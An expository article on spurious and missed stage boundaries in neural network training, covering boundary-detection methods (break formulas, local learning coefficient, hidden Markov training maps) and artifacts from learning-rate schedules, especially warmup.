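# Spurious stage boundaries in neural network training: learning-rate schedules, data order and checkpoint spacing

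## How training is divided into stages

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes these weights over thousands or millions of small steps until the function does something useful, such as predicting the next word of a text. Researchers who study how networks develop often divide training into stages. A *stage boundary* is the point in training where, according to a study, one stage ends and the next begins.

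### Steps, losses and checkpoints

At each training *step* the program takes a *batch*, a small group of examples from the data, and computes the *loss*, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right ones. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and its loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact came next. The program then computes the gradient, which is the direction in weight space along which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way:

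$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t\, g_t$$

Here $w_t$ is the weights at step $t$, $g_t$ is the gradient on that step's batch, and $\eta_t$ is the *learning rate*, the number that scales each update. Adam and AdamW, two common optimizers, rescale $g_t$ separately for each weight before multiplying by the learning rate. A batch is a small sample of the data, so part of $g_t$ is random. This part is called *gradient noise*, and larger batches reduce it.

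The learning-rate *schedule* is the rule that sets the learning rate at each step of a run. Many schedules begin with a *warmup*, in which the rate rises from near zero to its peak, and later lower the rate again, which is called *decay*. The *seed* is a number that determines the run's random choices, mainly the initial weights and the order of the data, so changing the seed changes both.

A *checkpoint* is a copy of the weights saved at a given step, and the saved steps together form the *checkpoint grid*. Someone who studies a run afterwards usually has little more than the checkpoints and a log of the loss, and has to infer what happened between checkpoints.

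The loss of a large model tends to fall smoothly, so it is hard to tell from the loss when the model acquired a particular ability. Some abilities and internal structures nevertheless appear within a short period of training. One such structure is the *induction head*, an attention component that continues a sequence by copying what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. If researchers know when such a component forms, they can compare the checkpoints on either side, find the weights that changed, and rerun the training with an intervention to test whether the component is responsible for a new ability.

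There is also a safety motive. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal mechanisms behind a network's behaviour. It describes a gap between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it, and includes a chapter on learning dynamics, with sections on detecting transitions and forecasting a model's behaviour.

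Researchers place stage boundaries using rules that take different inputs. Seeds, learning-rate schedules and checkpoint spacing all affect these inputs and may cause a rule to place a boundary wrongly.

### Sharp changes in a structure or an ability

The most direct way to divide training into stages is to measure one quantity at every checkpoint and find where its curve bends. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) did this for grammar in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*. They used three seeds to train BERT, a 12-layer transformer that learns by filling in words hidden from a text.

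A transformer passes information between words through attention heads, which assign each word a set of weights over the other words. In "she bought a red bicycle", *red* modifies *bicycle* and *bicycle* is the object of *bought*. Some heads come to specialize in one such relation and put most of their weight on the word linked by it. Chen and colleagues call this syntactic attention structure. To measure it, they derived a parse from the attention weights on 1,000 grammatically annotated newspaper documents and scored how often the parse correctly identified the word that each word depends on. They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a test of nearly identical sentence pairs in which only one of the two is acceptable. The model scores a point when it rates the acceptable sentence as more probable.

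They then needed a definition of a bend. For a measure $f$ and a chosen distance $\Delta$ along the training axis, they define

$$\text{break}(f,\Delta) = \arg\max_t \; [f(t+\Delta) - f(t)] - [f(t) - f(t-\Delta)]$$

The formula picks the step at which the change over the next $\Delta$ steps most exceeds the change over the last $\Delta$ steps. Suppose a score is 10 at step 15,000, 12 at step 20,000 and 40 at step 25,000. With $\Delta$ = 5,000, the difference between the two changes at step 20,000 is (40 − 12) − (12 − 10) = 26, and the break lies there if no other step gives a larger value. Where no checkpoint exists at the required distance, Chen and colleagues infer the missing value from the checkpoints they have. The inputs are therefore the values of one measure, the steps at which the experimenter saved the weights, and $\Delta$.

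In all three runs the loss dropped steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps, and the formula placed two boundaries within this drop. The parsing score jumped at the start of the drop, which Chen and colleagues call the structure onset. The score then levelled off while the loss kept falling, and accuracy on BLiMP turned upward, which they call the capabilities onset. An estimate of the complexity of the network's representations declined for most of training but rose between the two onsets.

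That attention to syntactic neighbours came first does not by itself make it the cause of the grammatical ability. Chen and colleagues had a reason to doubt the link, since across seeds the amount of structure did not correlate with ability. They therefore changed the loss:

$$L(x) = L_{\text{MLM}}(x) + \lambda \sum_{i} \sum_{x_j \in D(x_i)} \gamma(x_i, x_j)$$

$L_{\text{MLM}}$ is the ordinary loss for filling in hidden words, $D(x_i)$ is the set of words that depend grammatically on word $x_i$, and $\gamma$ is the largest attention weight between $x_i$ and a given word in that set. A positive $\lambda$ penalizes attention to syntactic neighbours and a negative one rewards it. Suppressing this attention structure throughout training prevented the grammatical ability from emerging and made the models worse in the long run. Rewarding it throughout improved the loss early but made the final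 model worse. Suppressing it for only the first 3,000 steps gave a better model than ordinary training, but the advantage faded in longer runs. The first result matters most for the boundary because it links the structure onset to a later change in what the model can do.

### Plateaus in the local learning coefficient

Looking for a bend in a chosen measure requires knowing in advance what to measure. To avoid this requirement, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) used the *local learning coefficient* (LLC) in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, because they can estimate it for any network with a loss. The LLC is lower when the weights can vary in more ways without raising the loss.

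The definition goes by volume. Take a point $w^*$ where the loss has a local minimum, and consider the nearby weights whose loss lies within $\epsilon$ of that minimum. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks too, and leaving aside a logarithmic factor it does so as

$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the LLC. If the loss near the minimum is $w_1^2 + w_2^2 + w_3^2$, each weight can move a distance of order $\epsilon^{1/2}$, so the volume goes as $\epsilon^{3/2}$ and the LLC is 3/2. If $w_3$ has no effect on the loss, it contributes nothing and the LLC is 1. A weight that enters as a fourth power can move by $\epsilon^{1/4}$ and contributes 1/4. Multiplying $w_1^2$ by a thousand makes the valley much steeper in that direction and leaves the LLC as it was, so the quantity is not a measure of curvature.

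Nobody can compute the local learning coefficient (LLC) of a real language model exactly, so Hoogland and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They start several random walks through weight space from a checkpoint. Each walk follows the gradient with added noise, and a restoring force pulls it back toward the checkpoint. The estimate is the average loss along the walks minus the loss at the checkpoint, multiplied by a constant. The LLC is low if the loss barely rises as the weights move away from the checkpoint. The theory defines the LLC only at a minimum, and checkpoints from the middle of training are generally not minima, but the estimates were stable when the restoring force was strong enough. For the larger of their two language models, estimation took about 200 hours on one graphics processor, while training took about 6.

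To place the boundaries, Hoogland and colleagues fit a smooth curve (a Gaussian process) to the noisy LLC estimates and compute its slope with respect to $\log t$ rather than $t$, because the LLC, like the loss, changes more slowly as training goes on. They mark a boundary wherever the slope is zero. At a peak or a trough the slope passes through zero, so the boundary is unambiguous. Where a rising curve levels off before rising again, the slope may come close to zero without reaching it, so they set a tolerance below which a slope counts as flat and keep the flattest of any neighbouring flat points. Once someone has chosen the tolerance, the amount of smoothing, the interval between checkpoints and whether to use $t$ or $\log t$, the procedure needs no further human judgment. Its inputs are the weights at each checkpoint, a sample of data on which to compute the loss, and the times of the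 checkpoints.

The language model they applied it to has two attention-only layers and about 3 million weights. They trained it for 50,000 steps at a constant learning rate on a subset of the Pile, a large public text collection. They saved it every 10 steps, though most of the analysis used every hundredth step. The procedure divided training into five stages.

| Stage | Steps | Change in test loss | Change in LLC | What the model acquires |
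|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Statistics of token pairs |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common longer phrases, use of position |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Heads that attend to the previous token |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | No significant change found |

The LLC rises, falls during LM3 and rises again, so the boundaries at 6,500 and 8,500 steps are a peak and a trough. At 900 and 17,000 steps the curve levels off but rises before and after. The tolerance is meant for boundaries like these.

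Hoogland and colleagues filled in the last column of the table from separate measurements after they had placed the boundaries, and its match with the boundaries is their main evidence that the stages are meaningful. Near step 900, the model's predictions come closest to what one would guess from the current token alone. Until then, removing the model's information about word positions barely changes its loss, but from then on removing it increases the loss. During LM3 and LM4, two heads in the first layer increasingly attend to the preceding token, and during LM4, two heads in the second layer begin to look back to an earlier occurrence of the current token. Together, these four heads form the mechanism that copies repeated sequences.

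They repeated the analysis on a smaller transformer, with about 50,000 weights, that learns to solve linear regression problems from examples in its input. It also went through five stages. Curvature statistics, a more familiar way to describe the geometry of the loss, showed only one of the four boundaries that the LLC gave for this model.

### Latent states and the training map

A third approach uses only the weights, not abilities or the loss. *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) treats a training run as a path through a small number of states and finds those states with a hidden Markov model. The model assumes that the run is in one of $K$ states at each checkpoint and that the next state depends only on the present one. The states can't be observed directly, but each state $k$ produces observable measurements scattered around a mean $\mu_k$ with covariance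 $\Sigma_k$.

Hu and colleagues compute 14 summary statistics of the weights at each checkpoint, including the average size of the weights in a layer, the mean and variance of the weights, and the mean and variance of each weight matrix's singular values (the factors by which the matrix stretches its inputs). They rescale each statistic to mean zero and standard deviation one, using at most the first 1,000 checkpoints of the run, and fit a single model to runs from many seeds. To choose the number of states $K$, they hold out a fifth of the runs and pick the value with the best Bayesian information criterion, a score that favors good fit and penalizes extra parameters. The fitted model assigns each checkpoint to one state, and a stage boundary is a point where the assignment changes.

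Hu and colleagues draw the states as dots and the transitions that occurred in some run as arrows, and call the result a *training map*. Their clearest example comes from a one-layer transformer that learns addition modulo 113. Networks on this task typically memorize the training examples first and only much later start to answer unseen ones correctly, a delay known as grokking. Over 40 seeds, some runs reached this point thousands of passes through the data earlier than others, and the difference was related to their route through the map. All runs memorize in state 1, where they begin, and reach low loss in state 3. In the fastest runs, the overall size of the weights fell by 1.68 standard deviations and the run went straight from state 1 to state 3. Runs with a smaller fall (0.59) or a larger one (2.08) went through other states first and took longer.

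The results for image classification were simpler. All 40 runs of ResNet18, a standard image network, on the CIFAR-100 image dataset passed through the same states in the same order, and the size of the weights grew at each transition. A change of state shows only that the statistics of the weights have shifted. Linking it to what the network can do requires looking at the loss or accuracy separately, as Hu and colleagues did for the addition task.

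Other researchers have since used the method. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) applies it, again with 14 statistics of the weights, to language models that receive their training data in different orders, and produces a map with five states. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) studies a stream of data whose content drifts over time. Its model receives one representation of the weights for each time window and assigns each window to a state. The model cannot return to a state it has left, because the researchers assume that past periods of the stream do not come back.

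A standard hidden Markov model uses the same transition probabilities between every pair of consecutive checkpoints, however many training steps separate them.

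## Four ways a stage boundary can be spurious

A rule for placing boundaries returns a step number. A researcher who then reports that a stage boundary lies at step $t$ usually means more than the rule computed. The statement combines four claims:

1. Something in the network changed around step $t$ that was not changing in the same way before and after.
2. The change affected what the network computes, and not only the values of its weights.
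3. The change would recur if someone repeated the run with another seed.
4. Learning brought the change about. The experimenter did not trigger it by altering the learning rate, the batch size or the data at that moment.

If any of these four claims is false, the boundary is *spurious*. A *missed boundary* is the opposite error, in which all four claims hold for some step but nobody reports a boundary there.

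### When nothing in the network changed

Suppose a language model has a loss of 2.0 on web text and 1.2 on computer code, and the training data switch from web text alone to an even mixture of the two. The loss logged on each training batch drops from 2.0 to 1.6 at the switch, even though the weights have not changed. The loss on a fixed set of held-out validation data would not change at the switch. The network then starts to learn from the code, so a real change may follow the false one within a few hundred steps, and the two look like one event on the loss curve.

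A scoring rule can have the same effect. Suppose a model must produce 40 digits and scores a point only if all of them are right. If each digit is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, the model scores about 1.5%. At 99% per digit, it scores about 67%. The model did improve, but the timing of the jump depends on the length of the answer, and the jump would appear much earlier on a 5-digit test.

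Sceptics have used this argument to call the sudden abilities of larger models a mirage. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, tested it on small transformers that learn addition. They replaced the all-or-nothing score with the largest loss on any single token of the answer, which varies continuously, and the runs still fell into two clusters, successes and failures. Chen and colleagues also used continuous measures on the grammar results and found the same abrupt rise. The artefact does occur, but it can't be assumed in any given case, and switching to a continuous measure is an easy way to check for it.

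### When only the weights moved

Many different sets of weights produce the same function. In a network whose units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through, doubling every weight into a unit and halving every weight out of it leaves the output unchanged. But it changes the size and spread of the weights in both layers, so it could move a run from one of Hu and colleagues' latent states to another.

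This verdict can be premature. In the regression model that Hoogland and colleagues studied, the LLC fell between about 40,000 and 320,000 steps, while a large fraction of the weights in the final normalization module went to zero. The model came to compute its prediction from a few internal dimensions, and its outputs stopped depending on many of its weights. Over the same steps, its performance kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on sequences with unusually large input values. With a test set of only typical inputs, this stage could have been mistaken for a reorganization of the weights that didn't change what the network computes.

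Testing only outputs is also too narrow. In the same study's language model, the heads that would later copy repeated sequences began to read from and write to a shared part of the network's internal state during the second stage, before outputs or attention patterns measurably changed. This internal route from input to output is part of the computation, so a boundary drawn there would be real. Barez and colleagues point out more generally that behavioural and internal transitions need not coincide or be equally abrupt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, describes the late jump in grokking as a "delayed readout of a slow internal change".

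Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in the final stage of either of their models. They note that their measures may have missed something, and finding no change is weak evidence that only the weights moved, so both stages remain undecided.

### When the change belongs to one run

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined ten seeds at each of five sizes of Pythia, a public family of language models with many saved checkpoints. One task was to continue a repeated run of numbers. At the smaller sizes, some seeds never learned it, and the others learned it at widely different steps. At 160 and 410 million weights, all ten seeds learned it. The jumps in performance were real changes in computation. The researchers recovered most of the gain by imposing the attention patterns of up to 16 heads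 from the checkpoint after a jump on the checkpoint before it.

If a change occurs in seven of ten seeds, the boundary is not spurious, because the change recurs, but "models trained this way pass through this stage" overstates the result. The result supports only a rough estimate of how often the change occurs. If every run has the same independent chance of showing the change, the 95% confidence interval for that chance is about 35% to 93%. A change that appeared in only one seed of ten would still be a real event in that run, but the boundary would be spurious as a claim about the training recipe.

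How closely training runs must agree depends on the claim. Predicting when the next run will acquire an ability requires that the ability appear at the same step in each run, while arguing that one structure forms before another requires only that the order be the same.

### When the experimenter imposed the change

Learning-rate decay is the standard hard case. Experimenters often cut an image classifier's learning rate tenfold every 30 epochs (passes through the data), and accuracy jumps soon after each cut. *How Does Learning Rate Decay Help Modern Neural Networks?* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2019) treats each decay as a boundary between stages. The jump appears on held-out images and recurs across runs, so the first three claims hold.

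In *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate*, Li, Wei and Ma (2019) designed an experiment in which a learning-rate cut determines when the network learns a particular feature. They added a patch of 7 × 7 pixels, easy to memorize and related to the correct label, to CIFAR-10 images. About 20% of the examples contained only the original image, 16% only the patch, and 64% both. A network with a small learning rate learned the patch almost immediately. A network with a large learning rate learned it only after the rate fell at epoch 30. In a third run, with a small rate and artificial noise inside the network, the network learned the patch only after the experimenters reduced the noise at epoch 30.

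Does the boundary at epoch 30 mark a stage of development?

One view is that stages created by a learning-rate schedule are still real, because even a constant rate is a schedule and no run could show the order of learning without one. Li et al.'s networks learned in one order at a large rate and in the other order at a small rate, and neither order is more natural. Stages set by the schedule can also differ in what the network learns. You et al. trained a standard image network on ImageNet, a large photo collection, and cut the rate twice. Between the ends of the second and third stages, accuracy on ImageNet rose from 69.3% to 75.9%, but accuracy at classifying sketches with the network's frozen internal features slipped from 64.6% to 64.2%. The features learned after the last cut were apparently more specific to ImageNet.

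Others argue that a boundary created by a scheduled learning-rate cut doesn't show the order in which structure must be learned, because moving the cut moves the boundary. You et al. replaced the fixed schedule with a rule that cut the rate once the loss had levelled off. This shortened the run from 90 epochs to 81, and final accuracy was 75.9%, compared with 75.8% under the fixed schedule. On an artificial dataset with separate simple and complex patterns, most of the gain after each cut came from the complex ones. Someone who saw only that run might conclude that complex patterns have to wait for a later stage of training, but a small constant rate also learned them and reached roughly the same accuracy on clean data. After they added 10% noisy examples, starting with a large rate helped.

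The order in which a network learns two structures is evidence that one depends on the other only if that order holds when the schedule changes. In Li and colleagues' large-rate run, the network learned ordinary image features first and the patch second. The small-rate run learned the patch first, so the patch does not build on those features. The same requirement applies to a constant-rate run, as defenders of imposed stages can point out, because a constant rate is also one schedule among many.

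The timing and content of an imposed change can have different causes. In the two-layer network that Li and colleagues analysed mathematically, a large learning rate creates so much noise that the network can't hold the configuration it needs for the memorizable pattern. Lowering the rate removes this obstacle, so the experimenter determines when the network can learn the pattern, but the network still learns it through ordinary gradient updates.

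Imposed boundaries are fine for describing one particular model. An auditor choosing which checkpoints to inspect should look on both sides of a decay, since the network differs there whatever the reason. So should a developer choosing a checkpoint to adapt to a new task, and You and colleagues suggest publishing checkpoints from different stages for that purpose. Imposed boundaries mislead when someone uses them to argue that one structure is a prerequisite for another, to forecast a run with a different schedule, or to show that a new measure detects internally driven development. Agreement between seeds doesn't rule out these errors, because every seed follows the same schedule. For these uses, an imposed boundary counts as spurious until a run with a different schedule shows otherwise.

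### Missed boundaries

A smooth curve can hide sharp events. If a model learns many skills, each abruptly but at its own time, the average of all those abrupt drops is close to smooth. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for the hidden drops by splitting the loss in two ways. They followed the loss on each example separately, and they divided each example's change in loss among directions in weight space:

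$$L(x;w_{t+1}) - L(x;w_t) \approx \sum_b \langle b, \nabla L(x;w_t)\rangle\,\langle b, w_{t+1}-w_t\rangle + \text{a curvature term}$$

Here $x$ is one example and $t$ is the checkpoint number. Each $b$ is a direction along which the loss curved strongly at some checkpoint. The first factor measures how steeply the loss on $x$ changes along $b$, and the second how far the weights moved in that direction. Kangaslahti and colleagues then grouped examples whose curves along the same direction dropped together, and dated each drop with the break formula Chen and colleagues used.

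They tried this on a model that adds three-digit numbers. Grouping the examples by their ordinary loss curves separated them by which digit of the answer the model was predicting. Grouping by direction also recovered the skill of carrying a digit, which the ordinary curves had not separated out.

The other rules for placing stage boundaries can miss changes too. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large changes, such as the arrival of in-context learning (using earlier text in the input to improve later predictions), to affect the LLC enough to show up between plateaus. A checkpoint grid that is too coarse can also merge two changes into one. A list of boundaries therefore includes only the changes that one measure could detect on one grid, and a long quiet stage is not evidence that nothing changed during it.

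### Gradual changes and the term "phase transition"

The sharpness of a change doesn't show whether a stage boundary is spurious. A slow change can still have real boundaries, and Hoogland and colleagues expect changes in larger models to be more gradual, with brief plateaus between them. A tenfold cut in the learning rate produces a very sharp jump, but at a time the experimenter chose.

The sharpness of a transition is a matter of degree. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) compares the length of a transition with the total learning time. In a deep linear network, whose layers only multiply their input by matrices, progress on each pattern follows an S-shaped curve, and the steep part takes up a smaller share of the learning time when the initial weights are smaller. In a network without a hidden layer, the transition takes up the whole learning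 time, and no stages appear. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) uses a stricter definition, under which training is stage-like if the network completely learns one skill before it begins the next. Runs with overlapping skills don't meet this definition, although each skill may have a clear onset.

Many researchers call any such change a phase transition, and others object to the term. In physics, it means that the state a system favours switches abruptly as an outside parameter, such as temperature, crosses a critical value. *The large learning rate phase of deep learning* (2020) comes close to this sense. It analyses a simple network in the limit of very large width and finds a sharp switch in behaviour at a learning rate of $2/\lambda_0$, where $\lambda_0$ measures the curvature of the loss at the start. The loss falls steadily only below that rate. But the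 switch separates runs with different learning rates, not two periods of one run.

Researchers use "phase transition" more loosely for events during training. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) calls any period of roughly constant regret (shortfall from the best possible reward) a phase, and the move to the next one a phase transition. Barez and colleagues apply the term to qualitative shifts without assuming that they are discontinuous. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) cites a warning from the physicist Yasaman Bahri and colleagues that deep learning runs far from thermal equilibrium, which makes the term a metaphor.

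Singular learning theory, the source of the LLC, gives the term a precise meaning, though for a different process. Bayesian inference assigns probability to regions of weight space, and the favoured region is the one with the lowest free energy, approximately

$$F_n \approx n\,\ell + \lambda \log n$$

where $n$ is the number of data samples, $\ell$ the loss in the region and $\lambda$ its LLC. Suppose region B has a loss 0.01 lower than region A and an LLC 5 higher. With 1,000 samples the loss advantage is worth 10 and the complexity costs about 35, so A wins. The preference switches to B at about 4,170 samples. This is a *Bayesian phase transition*. A *dynamical* one is a change in the path of the optimizer, which lingers near one critical point of the loss (a place where the gradient is zero) and then moves on to another.

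Sceptics accept that S-shaped loss curves are common, but doubt that anything like a switch of free energy underlies them in realistic networks. Induction heads, for example, need several parts to work together. Each part gains little until the others exist, so learning starts slowly and then accelerates, with no change in which state is favoured. Defenders reply that dynamical transitions are easy to observe, and that the theory suggests a Bayesian transition can underlie one only if the later region has lower loss and a higher LLC. They concede that nobody had established this connection beyond toy networks at the time, and Hoogland and colleagues also say the general connection is still to be understood.

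In one of their own stages, between steps 6,500 and 8,500, the loss and the LLC of their language model both fell. By the formula, the later weights would have the lower free energy at every sample size, so there is no critical size at which the posterior could switch from favoring the earlier weights to favoring the later ones. An S-shaped curve is enough to support a claim about the optimizer's path, but a claim about a Bayesian transition needs estimates of the loss and the LLC on both sides of the boundary, and here those estimates count against it.

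## The end of learning-rate warmup

In most runs, the first scheduled change is the end of warmup, which comes at a step the experimenter chose. A network learns slowly while the rate is low and faster as the rate rises, so warmup shifts the timing of what happens early in training. It can also put a bend in the loss curve at a step where nothing distinctive happened in the network.

### Why training starts at a low rate

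A large learning rate causes problems where the loss curves steeply. Suppose the loss along one direction is $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda x^2$, where $x$ is the distance from the minimum and $\lambda$ is the curvature. The gradient is $\lambda x$, so one step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ turns $x$ into $(1-\eta\lambda)x$. With $\lambda = 25$ and a rate of 0.06, $x$ becomes $-0.5x$ and the weights settle. With a rate of 0.1, $x$ becomes $-1.5x$, and every step overshoots by more than the one before. The limit for stability is $\eta = 2/\lambda$, so the largest curvature in any direction, called the *sharpness*, sets the largest stable rate.

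Older explanations of warmup were that the first gradients of a randomly initialized network carry little information, or that Adam's running averages need more batches before they are reliable. *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2024) tested several kinds of network with both plain gradient descent and Adam, and concluded that warmup helps mainly by allowing a higher peak learning rate. Warmup gives the sharpness time to fall before the rate reaches its peak.

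Alimisis, Islamov and Lucchi (2025), in *Why Do We Need Warm-up?*, offer a reason why sharpness is a problem at the start in particular. They bound the curvature by the loss itself:

$$\|\nabla^2 f(w)\| \le H_0 + H_1\,(f(w) - f^*)$$

Here $f(w)$ is the loss, $f^*$ its lowest possible value, and $H_0$ and $H_1$ are constants. At the start the loss is high, so the bound allows high curvature and the safe rate is low. As the loss falls, the safe rate rises. The resulting schedule divides the planned rate by $\max(1, \text{loss}/C)$. With $C = 4$, a loss of 10 gives 40% of the planned rate, and the full rate applies once the loss falls to 4. On language models of 70, 160 and 410 million weights, this schedule did about as well as a tuned linear warmup, and both did better than no warmup.

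Warmup can take up a large part of a training run. Topollai and Choromanska (2026), in *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains*, trained many small language models with a linear warmup followed by a constant rate. They found that the warmup giving the lowest loss is often far longer than the shortest one that prevents a run from failing. Their best 128,000-step runs used warmups of 30,000 steps for models with 60 million weights, 50,000 steps for 100 million and 40,000 steps for 350 million. A bend caused by the end of warmup could therefore lie more than a third of the way through a run.

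### The bend that warmup puts in a loss curve

Let the peak rate be $E$ and the length of the warmup $W$ steps. During a linear warmup the rate at step $t$ is $Et/W$, and the *cumulative learning rate*, the sum of the rates of all steps so far, is the area of a triangle with base $t$ and height $Et/W$. After step $W$ every further step adds $E$:

$$S(t) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{E\,t^2}{2W} & t \le W \\[2mm] E\left(t - \dfrac{W}{2}\right) & t > W \end{cases}$$

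Dividing by $E$ converts this into full-rate steps. With a warmup of 1,000 steps, the run has done the equivalent of 125 full-rate steps by step 500 and 500 by step 1,000. From then on it stays 500 full-rate steps behind a run without warmup. Topollai and Choromanska use the same quantity, $T - W/2$ for a run of $T$ steps, to measure how much a longer warmup reduces early progress.

Suppose the loss falls by 0.001 per full-rate step, without any change in what or how the network is learning. It falls by 0.005 over the first 100 steps, by 0.095 over steps 900 to 1,000, and by 0.1 over every 100 steps after that. Plotted against training steps, the curve steepens twentyfold and then becomes a straight line at step 1,000, even though the same loss plotted against $S$ is a straight line throughout.

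A person judging the curve by eye could easily take step 1,000 for a stage boundary. The break formula that Chen and colleagues used on BERT would instead report a step within the warmup, and which step it reported would depend on measurement noise. For a score that rises steadily with $S$, the formula gives the same value at nearly every step of the warmup, half that value at step $W$, and zero soon after. Hoogland and colleagues trained their language model at a constant rate, so none of its boundaries, including the early one at step 900, can come from warmup.

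### How far a real event moves

The obvious control is to change the length of the warmup and see whether the boundary moves. But real events move too, because warmup delays all learning. If an event needs $n$ full-rate steps, setting $S(t) = En$ gives its time:

$$t = \sqrt{2Wn} \ \text{ if } n \le W/2, \qquad t = n + W/2 \ \text{ otherwise}$$

| | No warmup | $W$ = 1,000 | $W$ = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
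| Event that needs 300 full-rate steps | 300 | 775 | 1,095 |
| Event that needs 500 full-rate steps | 500 | 1,000 | 1,414 |
| Event that needs 20,000 full-rate steps | 20,000 | 20,500 | 21,000 |
| End of the steepening caused by warmup | none | 1,000 | 2,000 |

Real boundaries can therefore move when the warmup changes, so identifying an artifact requires measuring how far the boundary moves. Doubling the warmup doubles the step at which the steepening ends, but delays a real event within the warmup by only about 41%. A real event after the longer warmup ends is delayed by half the added warmup, here 500 steps.

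The event that needs 500 full-rate steps falls exactly at the end of the shorter warmup, so in a single run nobody could tell it from the bend that the end of warmup causes. With the longer warmup, the event comes at step 1,414 and warmup ends at step 2,000. A similar coincidence occurs in the Pythia models, where warmup ends close to other early events.

In a harder case, an artifact moves exactly as a real event would. Losses rarely fall in a straight line. Suppose the part of the loss that the network can still remove shrinks by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7) every 600 full-rate steps. Without warmup, the loss curve is steepest at step 0 and flattens from there. With a warmup of $W$ steps, it starts flat because the rate is near zero, and it is steepest at step $\sqrt{600W}$. This is step 775 for a warmup of 1,000 steps and step 1,095 for one of 2,000, the same steps as the event in the first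 row of the table.

Two tests distinguish a real sudden drop in the loss from an artifact of warmup. When the loss is plotted against cumulative learning rate, a smooth loss curve is steepest at the very start, while a real drop is still sudden and occurs at the equivalent of 300 steps at the full learning rate. In a run with little or no warmup, if such a run is stable, the real drop moves to about step 300 and the artifact disappears.

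### Where the cumulative learning rate misleads

All of this assumes that a step at half the learning rate advances training half as far. *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* (2025) gives some support for summing rates. It fitted a formula built from sums of learning rates to at most three runs, and the formula then predicted loss curves under schedules not used in the fit. But the formula needs several power-law terms and treats the rates summed during warmup as a separate quantity, so a single running total appears too simple.

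One reason is that directions in weight space respond differently to the learning rate. In a direction with curvature $h$, each step of gradient descent multiplies the loss by $(1-\eta h)^2$. If $\eta h$ is 0.01 at the peak rate, a full-rate step removes about 2% of the loss and a half-rate step about 1%, as the simple model assumes. If $\eta h$ is 1.9 at the peak, a full-rate step removes 19% and a half-rate step removes 99.75%, so warmup speeds up learning in such a sharp direction. Topollai and Choromanska use this to explain why a long warmup can help late in training. In their experiments, one of two stable runs had a longer warmup. It started worse but overtook the other after both warmups had ended. Shifting the time axis by $W/2$ steps cannot reproduce this crossing.

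*Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) suggests a second reason. It describes the loss as a steep valley with a river along its floor. At a high learning rate, the weights move quickly along the river but bounce between the hillsides, which raises the measured loss. The paper analyzes the constant and decaying parts of the schedule, but the same picture implies that during warmup the bouncing grows with the rate and hides part of the progress. When warmup ends, the bouncing stops growing, so the measured loss should start to fall faster at that moment, turning the smooth bend into a corner.

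The simple model is least accurate when early training is unstable. Once the learning rate passes $2/\lambda$, the weights swing further with each step and the loss rises. The swings carry the network to a region of lower sharpness, which raises the limit above the learning rate again, and the loss recovers. This is called a *catapult*. Suppose the sharpness $\lambda$ stays at 25 while the rate climbs linearly to 0.2. The rate crosses the limit of 0.08 at step 400 with a 1,000-step warmup and at step 800 with a 2,000-step one. So the step at which a catapult occurs is proportional to $W$, as it is for the bend.

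In practice the sharpness changes during warmup. Kalra and Barkeshli describe two cases, which depend mainly on how the network is initialized and parameterized. If the sharpness falls on its own early in training, a longer warmup makes catapults later and smaller. If it rises on its own, the rising learning rate and the rising sharpness both push training toward the limit, and small catapults then repeat for the rest of the warmup. In both cases the drop in sharpness during a catapult is a real change in the weights, but the rising learning rate triggers it, so a stage boundary placed there marks a change imposed by the schedule.

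Adam rescales each weight's gradient, so the size of a step depends more on the learning rate than on the size of the gradient. The cumulative learning rate is therefore closer to a limit on how far each weight can have moved than to a measure of how much the loss should have fallen. Stability depends on the *preconditioned sharpness*, the sharpness after this rescaling. Kalra and Barkeshli found that it typically starts high, even with large batches, which counts against the explanation that Adam has seen too little data. They also point out that early instabilities may persist in Adam's running averages. If they do, two runs with the same cumulative learning rate can be in different states.

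For AdamW, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, give the limit on the preconditioned sharpness as

$$\left(\frac{2}{\eta} - \gamma\right)\frac{1+\beta_1}{1-\beta_1}$$

where $\gamma$ is the strength of weight decay (a steady pull of the weights toward zero) and $\beta_1$ sets how long the optimizer remembers past gradients. The limit comes down as the rate goes up. In their language models the preconditioned sharpness followed the schedule: the warmup pushed it down, it stayed at the limit while the rate was constant, and it rose when the rate decayed. A study that used curvature as its measure would thus find a boundary at the end of warmup at any of the three peak rates they tried, and would learn from it mostly what the schedule was.

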